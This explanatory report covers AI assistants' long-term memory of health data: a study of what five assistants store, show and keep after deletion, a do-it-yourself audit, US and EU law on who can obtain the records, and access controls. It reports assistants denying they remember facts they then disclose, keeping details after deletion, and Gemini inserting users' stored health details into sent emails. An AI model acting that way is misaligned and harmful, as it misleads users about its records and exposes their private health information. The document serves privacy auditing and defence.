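The researchers invented two people and gave each one 83 details, from blood type and diagnoses to income and family quarrels. They chose rare but plausible values so that an assistant was unlikely to produce one by chance. Each persona mentioned the details in ordinary chats, for example while asking for help with an email, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chat history, leaving only what the assistant had put in its long-term memory. To look for the details, they read the memory page, asked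 what the assistant remembered in general, and asked about each detail by name. They repeated each test three times.

The table gives the share of the 83 details that each method recovered. A detail counts as stored if any of the three recovered it.

| Assistant | Stored | Memory page | General question | Specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Replika | about 59% | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |
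| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |

ChatGPT stored 67 of the 83 details, including 91% of those about health, and its memory page showed 33. So a user who checked the page would have seen about half of what ChatGPT could still repeat. Across the five products, specific questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the details than the memory page showed.

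For Claude, the page and the specific questions recovered the same number of details, and Jarin and colleagues report a gap of zero. But some of the details differed. Claude stored 26 in total and showed only 21 on the page, omitting five. Comparing totals can hide such omissions, so a tester should compare the lists item by item.

OpenAI describes its summary as incomplete, so the details missing from it don't necessarily come from a secret store. Some answers may also have come from copies of deleted chats that the companies had not yet erased. Either way, users can't correct or remove a fact they don't know is stored.

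Google has since added a memory summary that gathers what Gemini remembers in one window (Ellis, 2026, *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*). Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page* reports that paying users in the United States are getting it first. Gemini's 0% is therefore out of date for some people, but perhaps not for those with free accounts like the ones tested. Checking whether the new page is complete would require the same item-by-item comparison.

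The wording of a question also affected what the assistants revealed. Copilot replied that it had no birth date for one persona, then gave the date in response to a less direct prompt. Replika gave no health details when the researchers asked for them directly, but used them when a task called for them. On average, tasks drew out health details in 14% of attempts, compared with 10% for direct questions. An assistant's statement that it doesn't remember something is therefore poor evidence that the information isn't stored.

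A single question is also weak evidence of what an assistant has stored. ChatGPT eventually gave 71.1% of the details in response to specific questions, but only 35.0% of its individual answers were correct. If an assistant produces a stored fact half the time it is asked, asking three times will fail to reveal the fact only one time in eight.

In another set of accounts, the personas pasted in text with wording that an assistant could mistake for a request to save something, as people might do innocently with an old email. Storage rose from 39.8% to 65.1% for Copilot and from 31.3% to 47.0% for Claude, with smaller increases for Gemini and ChatGPT and a decrease for Replika. The assistants accepted names and account numbers less readily than most other details, including health details, so a safeguard that looks for identifiers can easily miss a diagnosis.

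### What remained after deletion

Jarin and colleagues then deleted the stored memories as well, waited 48 hours and asked again. The first two columns below give the share of direct questions that each assistant answered correctly in the ordinary-chat condition. After full deletion, this share is a leakage rate, the share of attempts in which an assistant discloses a stored detail it should not. The last column gives the leakage rate for the indirect prompts.

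| Assistant | Direct questions, chats deleted | Direct questions, everything deleted | Indirect prompts, everything deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 6.4% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | 12.1% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 13.7% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 2.9% |

Deleting everything worked well for Claude and Gemini, but it reduced ChatGPT's correct answers by only about a quarter and made almost no difference to Copilot's. ChatGPT could still give details including ulcerative colitis, drug use and a break with the persona's parents. On questions about mental health, Replika's leakage rate was about 69%.

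These figures are a poor guide to choosing a product. Copilot's leakage rate on direct questions was 1.9% in the accounts with pasted text and 23.8% in the others, while Gemini's was 7.9% and 0.0%. Pasting in old emails is unlikely to make Copilot's deletion work so much better. With only two personas, one failed or slow deletion could shift an average a long way. The table shows that deletion can fail to take effect within two days, but not how often this happens on each product.

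The 48-hour wait also matters because OpenAI warns that deletions take time to spread through its systems, and some of its stated deletion periods run to 30 days. A detail that ChatGPT can still repeat after two days might be gone after five weeks.

Gemini's results suggest that timing could matter a good deal. The researchers could not use Google's option to delete all memories, so they followed the same chat-deletion steps at both stages. Gemini's correct answers still fell from 10.3% to 0.0%, possibly because the first round came before the deletion had fully taken effect.

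The ChatGPT test had a different complication, because OpenAI was preparing to move free accounts to dreaming around that time and the researchers deleted memories through the control for the older saved list. Some of what remained may have come from a background summary that had not yet been updated. Even so, someone who used every delete control she could find would reasonably expect ChatGPT to stop mentioning her colitis within days.

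Some correct answers could also be lucky guesses. Few people would guess ulcerative colitis, but the 83 details include gender, language, country and marital status, which have only a few likely values. The usual way to measure luck is to ask the same questions on an account that never received the facts, but Jarin and colleagues describe no such control account. Their other results partly make up for this. After deletion, Claude answered only about three of roughly 500 direct questions correctly, and Gemini answered none. If the answers were easy to guess, both should have done better. But assistants differ in how willing they are to guess, so these results don't establish how many of ChatGPT's correct answers were luck, though it is unlikely that most were.

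Jarin and colleagues do not mention notifying the five companies or receiving any response, and none appears to have replied publicly. The companies may have explanations that an outside test can't reveal, such as a backlog of deletions that month.

Data can remain stored after an assistant stops repeating it or can no longer use it. *Your Android phone may remember AI chats you thought you deleted* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Georgia Tech researchers built a tool that recovers deleted conversations from AI apps running on the phone itself. In one experiment, the tool recovered 26 facts, while only 14 were available through the original session. The tool needs forensic access to the phone's data, and the work doesn't show that anyone could do the same with a cloud service such as ChatGPT. Gemini's 0.0% means that Gemini did not give the details, but Google may not have erased them.

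### Stored details in outgoing email

A fact in memory can also reach someone other than the user. Jarin and colleagues gave Gemini access to email and checked whether the messages it sent contained details from its memory that were not in the current chat. Gemini disclosed the detail being tested in 31.9% of attempts, and it disclosed 59 of the 83 details at least once. The disclosed details included severe anaemia, emergency treatment after a miscarriage, and heavy drinking with blackouts. Gemini disclosed only 10% of identifiers, such as passport numbers.

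The 31.9% comes from prompts the researchers designed to draw out particular details, on accounts with all memory switched on and the pasted text already stored there, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary Gemini emails disclose something private. They tested only Gemini because the other four assistants did not send emails on their own during the experiments, so the result doesn't show that Gemini is worse than its competitors. It shows that an assistant can pass on a health detail that nobody typed into the conversation, which is enough reason to test any product that combines memory with email before connecting it to patient data. Defences have to limit both what the assistant can retrieve and where it can send it.

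### A small audit with a control account

Someone approving an assistant can run a smaller version of this test by hand, using two new accounts with the same plan, country and settings. Only the test account receives the facts; the other is a control.

1. **Invent a synthetic patient with ten facts.** Choose ones that are hard to guess. "Takes lithium" is a poor choice, because an assistant that has to name a drug for bipolar disorder may well pick lithium. An allergy to chlorhexidine, a common antiseptic, is better, as is a collarbone broken on 9 March 2011.
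2. **Enter the facts by different routes.** For example, type four in ordinary chats, put three in an uploaded PDF and ask the assistant to remember the other three. If a fact survives deletion, its route suggests which copy remained.
3. **Copy the memory page, then ask about every fact.** Use one direct question ("Do I have any allergies?") and one task that needs the fact ("Draft a note to my new dentist about anything she should know"). Ask each one three times, in separate chats. Put the same questions to the control account.
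4. **Delete everything.** Follow the company's own instructions for chats, memories and files, and note the time.
5. **Ask again after two days and after 35 days.** The early round shows what a user would experience soon after deleting. The later one allows for a 30-day deletion period.

The tester's questions must not contain the facts being tested, or the test will put them back. The assistant's answers can also put them back, because a chat in which it repeats an allergy is a new record of that allergy. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat with personalisation switched on avoids this because it creates no memories. In other products, the tester should delete the question chats along with everything else.

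Asking two questions about each of ten facts, three times each, gives 60 answers per account in each round. Three rounds on two accounts give 360 answers, which take about six hours to collect at one a minute. The results below are hypothetical.

| Round | Test account, correct answers | Control account, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 33 of 60 (55%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Two days after | 15 of 60 (25%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
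| 35 days after | 4 of 60 (6.7%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |

The control account's 5% is the rate of lucky guesses. Subtracting the control rate from the test rate, then dividing by one minus the control rate, estimates how often the test account used stored information. Two days after deletion, the estimate is (0.25 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 21%. After 35 days it is about 2%, which reflects a difference of only one answer between the two accounts.

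The tester should next look at individual facts. Suppose all three of the control's correct answers were "ibuprofen", when asked which painkiller the patient takes. That fact was too easy to guess, so the tester should exclude it from both accounts' results. If three of the test account's four correct answers after 35 days were also "ibuprofen", one correct answer remains out of 54. If that answer is the chlorhexidine allergy, the tester should make ten more attempts to elicit it from each account, because the control never produced it and few people have this allergy.

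The tester also needs to check the memory page against the assistant's answers. If the page listed four of the ten facts before deletion and the questions recovered eight, the assistant was using at least four facts that the page didn't show. The tester can then identify those facts and check whether they came from the PDF or from chat.

With Dreaming, a fact may fade from ChatGPT's memory in 35 days even if nobody deletes it. Adding a third account that is given the same facts, with none deleted, would show how much of the decline is due to deletion.

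An audit of this size is much better at detecting a deletion failure than at ruling one out. If one unusual fact returns repeatedly after 35 days, and never on the control account, that is strong evidence that deletion did not work. But if none of the nine remaining facts returns, as many as 28% of such facts could still be surviving deletion, because that survival rate would produce nine misses in a row about one time in twenty. If 30 facts were tested and none returned, this upper limit would fall to about 10%.

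## Finding out who can lawfully obtain the records

Anyone with a legal right to an assistant's records can obtain whatever it still stores, including a memory the user believes she deleted. For each possible recipient, a reviewer needs to know how they could obtain the data, what limits their access, and whether the user would ever find out. In the United States, much depends on whether HIPAA covers the copy being sought, and a patient like Dana has some copies of the same result that are covered and others that are not.

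### One laboratory result, from the hospital to ChatGPT

US law encourages patients to take their records elsewhere. HIPAA gives them a right to copies. The 21st Century Cures Act penalises "information blocking" (interfering with access to electronic records) and requires standard software connections that apps can use. As a result, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence*, patients now move their own records out of HIPAA's protection, often without knowing which rules apply afterwards.

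Suppose the portal that Dana linked in July contains her latest lithium level.

| Step | Who holds the result | Does HIPAA apply to that copy? |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory measures the lithium | The laboratory | Yes |
| The result appears in the portal | The hospital and its software supplier | Yes; the supplier is a business associate |
| Dana approves the connection and the hospital sends a copy | The hospital, until the copy leaves | Yes, but the hospital does not answer for what Dana's chosen app does later |
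| A record-linking firm passes it on | The firm, acting for Dana | Generally no |
| ChatGPT stores the synced copy | OpenAI | No |
| ChatGPT quotes the value, and a memory forms | OpenAI | No |
| Dana gives her psychiatrist a printout of the chat | The clinic | Yes, for the clinic's copy |

HIPAA stops applying to the copy of Dana's records when it reaches a company that works for her rather than for her hospital. JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI* explains that OpenAI is neither a covered entity nor a business associate for its consumer product. HIPAA still protects the hospital's original.

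The linking firm's status under HIPAA depends on who hired it. A firm such as b.well can be a business associate when an insurer pays it to run a service, and can fall outside HIPAA when it fetches records at a patient's request. A reviewer should ask the firm which role it has and what it keeps.

### A hospital's own assistant under a BAA

If Dana's hospital offered her an assistant, the same lithium level could stay protected by HIPAA throughout. The hospital would sign a business associate agreement (BAA) with the supplier. The agreement must limit how the supplier uses protected health information (PHI), require safeguards and breach reports, bind subcontractors to the same terms, and require the supplier to return or destroy the data when the contract ends, where feasible.

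OpenAI offers no business associate agreement (BAA) for Health in ChatGPT, which it does not intend for clinical use. It does offer one for ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians, which support HIPAA compliance. Developers can also get a BAA for OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build on its models. OpenAI reviews those requests case by case and approves most of them.

A signed BAA does not cover every feature of the software, and the main exception for an assistant with memory is a serious one. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists "improved memory", which draws on a member's past chats, among the features outside the BAA. It is off by default in the healthcare workspaces, and if an administrator turns it on, staff must keep PHI out of it. A hospital that buys ChatGPT for Healthcare because clinicians liked ChatGPT's memory could therefore turn on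 the one kind of memory its BAA does not cover. The exact name of a feature matters, because "shared memory" is covered.

OpenAI also warns that the BAA may not cover an outside service connected through an available feature, and that it does not automatically cover unlisted features. The contract may also differ from the help page. OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* lists ChatGPT Enterprise as an eligible service, but according to the help page, the BAA covers it only with a "Regulated Workspace". A hospital should check the version it signed.

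HIPAA lets a hospital share PHI for treatment, payment and its own operations without asking the patient. It also has exceptions for disclosures to courts and police.

| Question | Dana's consumer assistant | Hospital assistant under a BAA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the privacy terms? | The company, within consumer protection law | The parties to the contract, but never below HIPAA's minimum |
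| Can anyone sell the data? | OpenAI promises not to; some states require the user's authorization | Generally only with the patient's authorization |
| Can an opponent in a lawsuit get it? | Under the ordinary rules of evidence-gathering | With a court order, or a subpoena plus notice to the patient or a protective order |
| Can police get it? | Usually with a warrant for the content of chats; the company may also volunteer it in some situations | With a warrant or court order, and sometimes with a subpoena or written request that no judge has approved |
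| Can the patient see who received it? | Depends on the state | Yes, for six years back, but not for treatment, payment or operations |

The hospital's version is better on most rows, but not all. HIPAA offers a lot of protection against a company's future business plans, but less protection against the police than people tend to think.

### Staff, contractors, suppliers and connected apps

According to leaked documents described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The contractors can read whole conversations but do not see usernames. OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through.

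Memory makes this worse. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that reviewers can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, sometimes including past uses of the chatbot and where the person may live. A contractor assessing an answer about Dana's kidneys might also learn that the user drives a school bus and takes lithium. A contractor from her town could recognise her from those details, though a stranger could do little with them.

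A user is unlikely to find out that a human has read their chats. When Cox asked OpenAI where it tells people this may happen, the company did not answer, and after publication it pointed to a help page. The November health notice links to information on how OpenAI "uses and may review content". Anthropic told reporters that it also has humans review chats from users who turn on the relevant setting, after removing account identifiers. Turning off model improvement probably keeps most chats from this kind of reviewer, but it does not stop the separate safety checks, in which OpenAI's software flags conversations for human reviewers.

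Two lawsuits may clarify what counts as agreement to share chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action by two users who allege that OpenAI misled them about outside reviewers. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that, in a different case, OpenAI argued in August that the plaintiff had consented because its terms and privacy policy disclose that prompts may go to third parties. If courts accept that argument, terms that few people read would permit a good deal of sharing.

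More routinely, OpenAI may pass health data to suppliers that provide hosting, customer service, and safety monitoring, and they may use it only for their work for OpenAI. The health notice lists categories of suppliers but doesn't name them, so Dana cannot tell from it which companies have held her lithium level.

A connected app is different because the user chooses it, and once it has the data, its own terms apply. Anthropic states in its health data policy that a user who connects an outside service may be giving information directly to that service. If Dana asks an assistant to put her clinic visits in a calendar that her sister shares, the assistant may follow her instructions exactly and still reveal to her sister that she is seeing a psychiatrist. The permissions that control such transfers are a matter of design, but the legal analysis starts from the fact that she requested the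 transfer.

### A buyer of the company

OpenAI's health notice allows disclosure "in connection with a business transaction", which would ordinarily include a merger or sale. Other companies' policies often have similar clauses.

When a company goes bankrupt, a buyer may acquire its customers' data. The genetic testing company 23andMe sought bankruptcy protection in March 2025 with genetic data from about 15 million customers among its assets. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, wrote that any buyer should honour the company's privacy promises. More than two dozen states argued in court that the company needed customers' consent to sell their data. A nonprofit led by a 23andMe founder bought the business for $305 million and promised to keep the existing privacy policy.

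The customers knew about the sale because it was front-page news, and they had time to delete their accounts. The sale of a small health assistant to a data company would attract less attention. Washington State's health data law allows such a transfer without new consent if the buyer takes on the law's duties. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the company commits to notifying users before a sale, and whether deletion would be complete before the data changes hands.

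### Opponents in a lawsuit

In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. In *Private Thoughts, Public Evidence*, Giannoni (2026) tells fellow litigators that chatbot records are emerging as evidence in this process. Litigants usually request the records from the user, who therefore knows about the request.

Suppose a car hits Dana in May and she sues the driver, claiming that the crash caused the tremor in her hands. Her January question about why her hands had started to shake would be among the most useful documents the defence could find. Her lawyer could object to handing over unrelated chats, and a judge could limit who sees the rest. Once a lawsuit was likely, Dana could be penalised for destroying evidence if she deleted the January chat. The defence could also easily quote a saved memory such as "has had a hand tremor since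 January", which is short and gives a date, even if the assistant had worded it badly.

Health chats have already appeared in court cases, though the clearest examples come from users' own families. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and quoted months of his conversations with ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, which they had found on his phone. They could not have made their case without those chats, which matters when deciding whether companies should keep such records for as short a time as possible.

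### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

Parties to a lawsuit can also obtain the chats of users who aren't involved in it. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and sought ChatGPT logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced its journalism.

On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered free and paid consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with a zero-retention agreement. Until the duty to keep new logs ended in late September 2025, a chat that a user deleted disappeared from her view, but OpenAI kept a copy in separate storage. A ChatGPT user asked to intervene to protect his privacy, and the judge refused.

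The publishers first asked for 120 million logs, and OpenAI negotiated this down to 20 million (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). OpenAI then resisted producing the whole sample, arguing that almost all of the conversations were irrelevant to the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He reasoned that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, and that the smaller sample, the de-identification and a protective order limiting access adequately protected their privacy.

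The sample came from chats between December 2022 and November 2024. If only one conversation in twenty concerned the user's health, the sample contained a million health conversations. A person's chance of being included depends on how many chats she had. If OpenAI drew one conversation in a thousand, a rate chosen purely for illustration, a person with 500 conversations in that period would have a 39% chance of having at least one in the sample (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). She would not be notified, because removing identities also removes the information needed to contact her.

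In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and hiding its ability to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also complained that OpenAI had redacted the sample until it was, in the court's word, "unusable". According to Сизов, they further alleged that OpenAI had built a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own use before the lawsuit began. These are one side's claims, but the motion shows how the interests conflict, because the publishers want OpenAI punished for the kind of deletion that many users want. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the main question, whether OpenAI's copying was lawful, still awaited a ruling in early November.

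For someone approving an assistant, the practical lesson is that a promise to delete data within 30 days always has an unstated exception for court orders. The order in this case exempted customers whose contracts meant that OpenAI kept no logs, and a company cannot hand over records it never stored.

### Whether chats with an AI are privileged

Privilege keeps certain confidential communications out of evidence even when they are relevant. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, rejected a claim that it protected a defendant's conversations with a chatbot. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) describes how the defendant, Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing securities fraud charges, had used Claude to prepare notes on his defence. *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (Slashdot, 2026), which excerpts a Washington Post investigation,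 gives two of Rakoff's reasons, that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use it. Rakoff also found that Heppner could not expect the chats to be confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to the authorities.

A magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result the same month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case. The judge refused to make a woman who was representing herself give the company her ChatGPT material, treating ChatGPT as a tool she had used to prepare her case. Differences between the two cases help reconcile the rulings. The Michigan ruling rested on work-product protection, which covers a party's own preparation for a lawsuit. She could lose that protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or making such disclosure likely. Heppner had a lawyer, but the lawyer had not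 directed the work. Both are trial-level decisions that other courts need not follow.

Neither ruling concerned health. US federal courts recognise a privilege for confidential talks with a licensed psychotherapist, and most states protect patients' communications with their doctors. An assistant is neither a therapist nor a doctor, so Rakoff's reasoning would probably defeat a claim that Dana's chats about bipolar disorder are privileged. The outcome is less clear if she pastes in a letter from her psychiatrist. Rakoff found that sharing a lawyer's advice with Claude gave up the advice's protection, and an opponent could argue the same about the letter. A court might well treat the letter differently, particularly if the hospital had supplied the assistant as part of her care.

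OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued for a special protection for AI conversations, which would appeal to people who use a chatbot as a therapist. Depending on how lawmakers write it, the protection could also benefit AI companies by keeping those conversations out of court when a chatbot's advice injures someone. Lawmakers could avoid most of that problem by giving the privilege to the user and letting her or her family waive it.

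### Police and regulators

Police can look at a person's phone, ask the company, or receive a report that the company makes on its own initiative.

The user's phone is the simplest source. US police generally need a warrant to search a phone unless the owner agrees, and Michael Price, a litigator for a defence lawyers' association, told the Post that most people do agree. The user knows about this search, but she may not realise that it includes a year of health questions and a page of memories.

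Police will generally need a warrant to get the content of chats from the company, and a court can forbid the company to tell the user. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to government agencies in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier, according to the investigation that Slashdot excerpts. OpenAI has more than 900 million users, so this is about one account in 11 million. For most people, a contractor is much more likely than the police to read their chats.

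The risk falls mainly on people whose health care may be a crime. In Nebraska in 2022, police used a warrant to obtain Facebook messages in which a mother and her teenage daughter discussed abortion pills, and the mother later went to prison. A chatbot's history could hold the same kind of evidence, along with dates from a period tracker or a laboratory.

OpenAI also reports some users itself. Its software scans for signs of danger, and if a human reviewer finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company contacts the police. OpenAI declined to tell the Post how often it does this. The threshold is similar to the one at which many US therapists may or must break confidentiality, but a reviewer who sees a frightening message from someone in a manic episode has only the text, without a therapist's knowledge of the patient. The health notice also permits disclosure in other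 cases, such as to prevent fraud or if OpenAI decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms.

The Post's reporters found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. That is a minimum, since police and litigants do not have to present everything they obtain.

Regulators mostly want the company's documents. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC's October demands to Anthropic and OpenAI, each more than 50 pages long, cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The article does not mention a request for users' health chats, although incident records can contain them.

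### Employers, insurers and family

An employer can most easily obtain an employee's chats through an account it pays for. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) lists workplace tools among the ways others can reach a person's chats, and OpenAI's business workspaces have administrator features and a compliance interface for this kind of oversight. If Dana asked about her tremor on an account run by the school district, the district could quite possibly read the question, and a general notice in the staff handbook might be her only warning. US disability law limits what employers may ask about health and how they may act on the answers, but it offers little protection against a manager who has seen something and never mentions it. A personal account avoids this direct access, but if Dana sues her employer, it can use discovery to seek her chats, as any other opponent could.

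Dana's health insurer probably knows about the lithium already, because it paid for it. HIPAA allows the pharmacy to send that claim, and US law bars most health insurers from charging her more because of a diagnosis. Life and disability insurers are the greater concern, because they can usually take health into account and they ask applicants to authorise access to medical records. Nothing obvious prevents them from also asking for an assistant's health summary, at least in states without a specific rule. Documented cases are hard to find, so this is a plausible risk rather than a known practice. The federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act treats family history, such as her brother's kidney disease, as genetic information and stops health insurers and employers from using it against Dana, but it does not cover life or disability insurance.

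Relatives rarely need to make a legal request to see the records. A partner who knows the phone's passcode can read the chats, open the memory page or download the whole history, and the assistant may be unable to tell that the reader isn't Dana. In a divorce or custody dispute, the partner can also request the records formally.

Parents of teenagers have more limited control in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, a parent with a linked account can turn Health off, which deletes the synced data but leaves existing chats in place. The teenager can see that the setting has changed. For a 16-year-old with questions about contraception, whether a parent can read the health chats matters more than whether the parent can turn Health off, and the help page describes no right for parents to read them.

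### What US law still requires outside HIPAA

Congress gave the FTC power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and a broken privacy promise is a standard example of deception. The FTC can therefore enforce privacy promises that no health law required a company to make. The Future of Privacy Forum expects regulators to hold AI companies to their public statements about extra protection for health data.

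The FTC has also acted against companies that changed their privacy promises after collecting data. In 2023 it brought a case against 1Health, a genetic testing company also known as Vitagene, partly because the company had applied a looser privacy policy to data collected under a stricter one. The case is relevant to OpenAI's November change to its training terms. If a company promises in July not to train on a conversation and then trains on it under terms written in November, the FTC could make the same argument. Nothing public indicates that OpenAI has done so.

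The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers some companies that HIPAA does not. It applies to those that offer a "personal health record", meaning an electronic record of someone's health that can draw on several sources and is managed mainly for that person. An assistant that combines data from a hospital portal and Apple Health seems to fit that definition well, while a chatbot fits it less clearly if people only type in their symptoms. After a breach, the company must notify the people affected within 60 days, and must notify the FTC at the same time if 500 or more people are affected.

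Under the rule, a "breach" includes a company's own unauthorised disclosures as well as hacks. In the first case under the rule, in 2023, the discount pharmacy service GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million after the FTC alleged that it had shared users' prescription and health details with Facebook, Google and others for advertising, contrary to its promises. The rule does not restrict disclosures the user has authorised, which is another reason the dispute over consent in privacy policies matters.

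This system is weak because it depends on an agency with limited staff and many other priorities. Since 2023, the FTC has been examining whether OpenAI violated consumer protection law (Claims Journal, 2025). Its questions that year covered how the company retains and uses personal information, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. More than three years later, the agency has published no findings on that point. A newer FTC inquiry into both OpenAI and Anthropic began in summer 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It is still gathering evidence and concerns safety incidents more than health data.

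State laws can give the user rights of her own. The strongest is probably Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024. It covers information that identifies a consumer and relates to her health, including what a company infers from other data. A memory such as "may have stopped taking lithium" would therefore count. A company needs consent to collect such data beyond what the requested service requires, separate consent to share it, and a signed authorization to sell it. Consumers can ask for a list of the third parties that received their data. They can also have the data deleted, though the company has up to six months to remove it from backups. The law's most unusual provision lets consumers sue over violations.

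OpenAI names the Washington act and Nevada's similar law in its health notice. Nevada's law leaves enforcement to the state. California's medical confidentiality law treats some businesses that offer software for managing one's own medical information as health care providers. It could cover an assistant with a health profile, but a court would need to confirm that. If Dana lives in a state with none of these laws, she may have no right to learn who received her data. A reviewer should ask whether the company gives the Washington rights to every user or only to Washington residents.

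Proposals to close the gap have made limited progress. New York's legislature passed a health privacy bill similar to Washington's, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2025. In Congress, Senator Bill Cassidy introduced a bill in November 2025 to impose HIPAA-style duties on health apps and wearables. In July 2026, an article republished by EPIC still described OpenAI as not subject to any federal rule like the one that stops hospitals from selling diagnoses to advertisers. Cassidy's bill and the state laws may change, so both are worth rechecking before approving a product.

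### Health data under the GDPR

European law protects health data regardless of who holds it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats it as a special category of data, which a company may not process unless an exception applies. A hospital can rely on the exception for medical care by professionals bound to secrecy. A consumer assistant will usually need explicit consent for a stated purpose, which the user can withdraw at any time. A lithium level therefore keeps its special status when it moves from a hospital in Lyon to a chatbot, whereas in Ohio it would lose its main protection. The UK has kept nearly the same rules in its own version of the GDPR.

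The company must also inform people about who will receive their data. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that this duty applies when the company collects the data and is assessed from the company's own position. Constantin concludes that OpenAI cannot avoid informing users about contractors who read their chats by arguing that a contractor had no way of knowing who wrote the prompt. An earlier ruling of the same court gives people the right, in most cases, to get the actual names of recipients on request, which is more than Dana could get in most American states.

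Explicit consent works badly for anyone except the account holder. If Dana and her brother lived in Europe, she could consent to the processing of her own diagnosis but not his. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, which probably protects her, but the exemption doesn't cover the company. To store "brother has polycystic kidney disease" in a health profile, the company needs another justification, and it is hard to see which one fits. The Future of Privacy Forum raises the same problem for American law, where consent rules also tend to be written as if a record concerns one person.

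Enforcement is uneven here as well. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. In December 2024, Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, including €9 million for processing data without an adequate legal basis, and OpenAI said it would appeal. Strict rules also affect which products people are offered. For example, the connected version of Health in ChatGPT is available only in the United States.

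### Whether patients should move records out of HIPAA

The case for consumer tools begins with the patient's right to her own record. Hospitals have long made that right difficult to use, and the US government's portal had received more than 1,600 complaints about information blocking by February 2026. Dana has results from a hospital, a laboratory and a psychiatrist who may not read one another's notes. An assistant that notices a decline in her kidney function across all three sets of results could do her more good than any privacy rule. A law that stopped her from connecting her records to the assistant would protect the hospital's control over them at least as much as it protected her. She could still paste the same results into a chat by hand, with fewer safeguards.

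Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at EPIC, calls the loss of HIPAA protection "dangerous". The strongest reason to agree is that a company can change its own promises. A hospital that wants to use records in a new way must still comply with HIPAA, which it cannot change. OpenAI changed its terms for connected health data three times in 2026, apparently because it had set the original limits itself and was free to revise them. Users can leave when the terms change, but only if they notice, and by then their history may be the main reason they stay.

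This objection is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than that records should be kept away from consumer assistants. HIPAA does little to keep records from courts, allows a great deal of sharing that patients never hear about, and gives them no right to sue. Dana mainly loses legal minimum standards for the company's own conduct. Washington's act shows that a state can provide much of that protection without stopping anyone from connecting a portal. A company could also provide some of it by promising never to apply new terms to data it already holds unless the user agrees. The FTC could then treat a breach of that promise as deception.

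## Limiting what the assistant can retrieve and pass on

An assistant can disclose health data by answering the wrong person, or by including a private detail in a message it writes for the right one. For example, a mother might ask a clinic's assistant about her teenage son's test results, or an assistant drafting a user's job application might mention that she takes lithium. Checking who is asking would prevent the first disclosure but not the second, because the user is allowed to see everything the assistant remembers about her. To prevent the second, the software has to check where the text is going.

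### How software should handle one request

Suppose a nurse asks a clinic's assistant whether a patient's kidney function has got worse. A well-designed system goes through six steps and refuses the request if a check fails or if it lacks the information to complete a check.

1. Verify the person. The nurse's identity comes from the clinic's login system, never from what she types in the chat.
2. Restrict the search to that patient. Memory software usually ranks stored items by how closely they match the question. If it ranks everyone's items together, another patient's kidney results can come top. Removing them afterwards prevents the leak but may leave the nurse with an incomplete answer, because they took places that her own patient's results should have had.
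3. Check role and purpose. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) gives a rule for a nurse who wants to read an assigned patient's record. The system allows it if it has verified her login and she has a treatment relationship with the patient. Otherwise it refuses, unless another rule permits the access.
4. Retrieve the minimum. This question needs a year or so of kidney values and the drugs that affect them. It doesn't need the patient's address or a letter from a therapist.
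5. Check the output. The software looks for other patients' details and confirms that everyone who will receive the text may see it.
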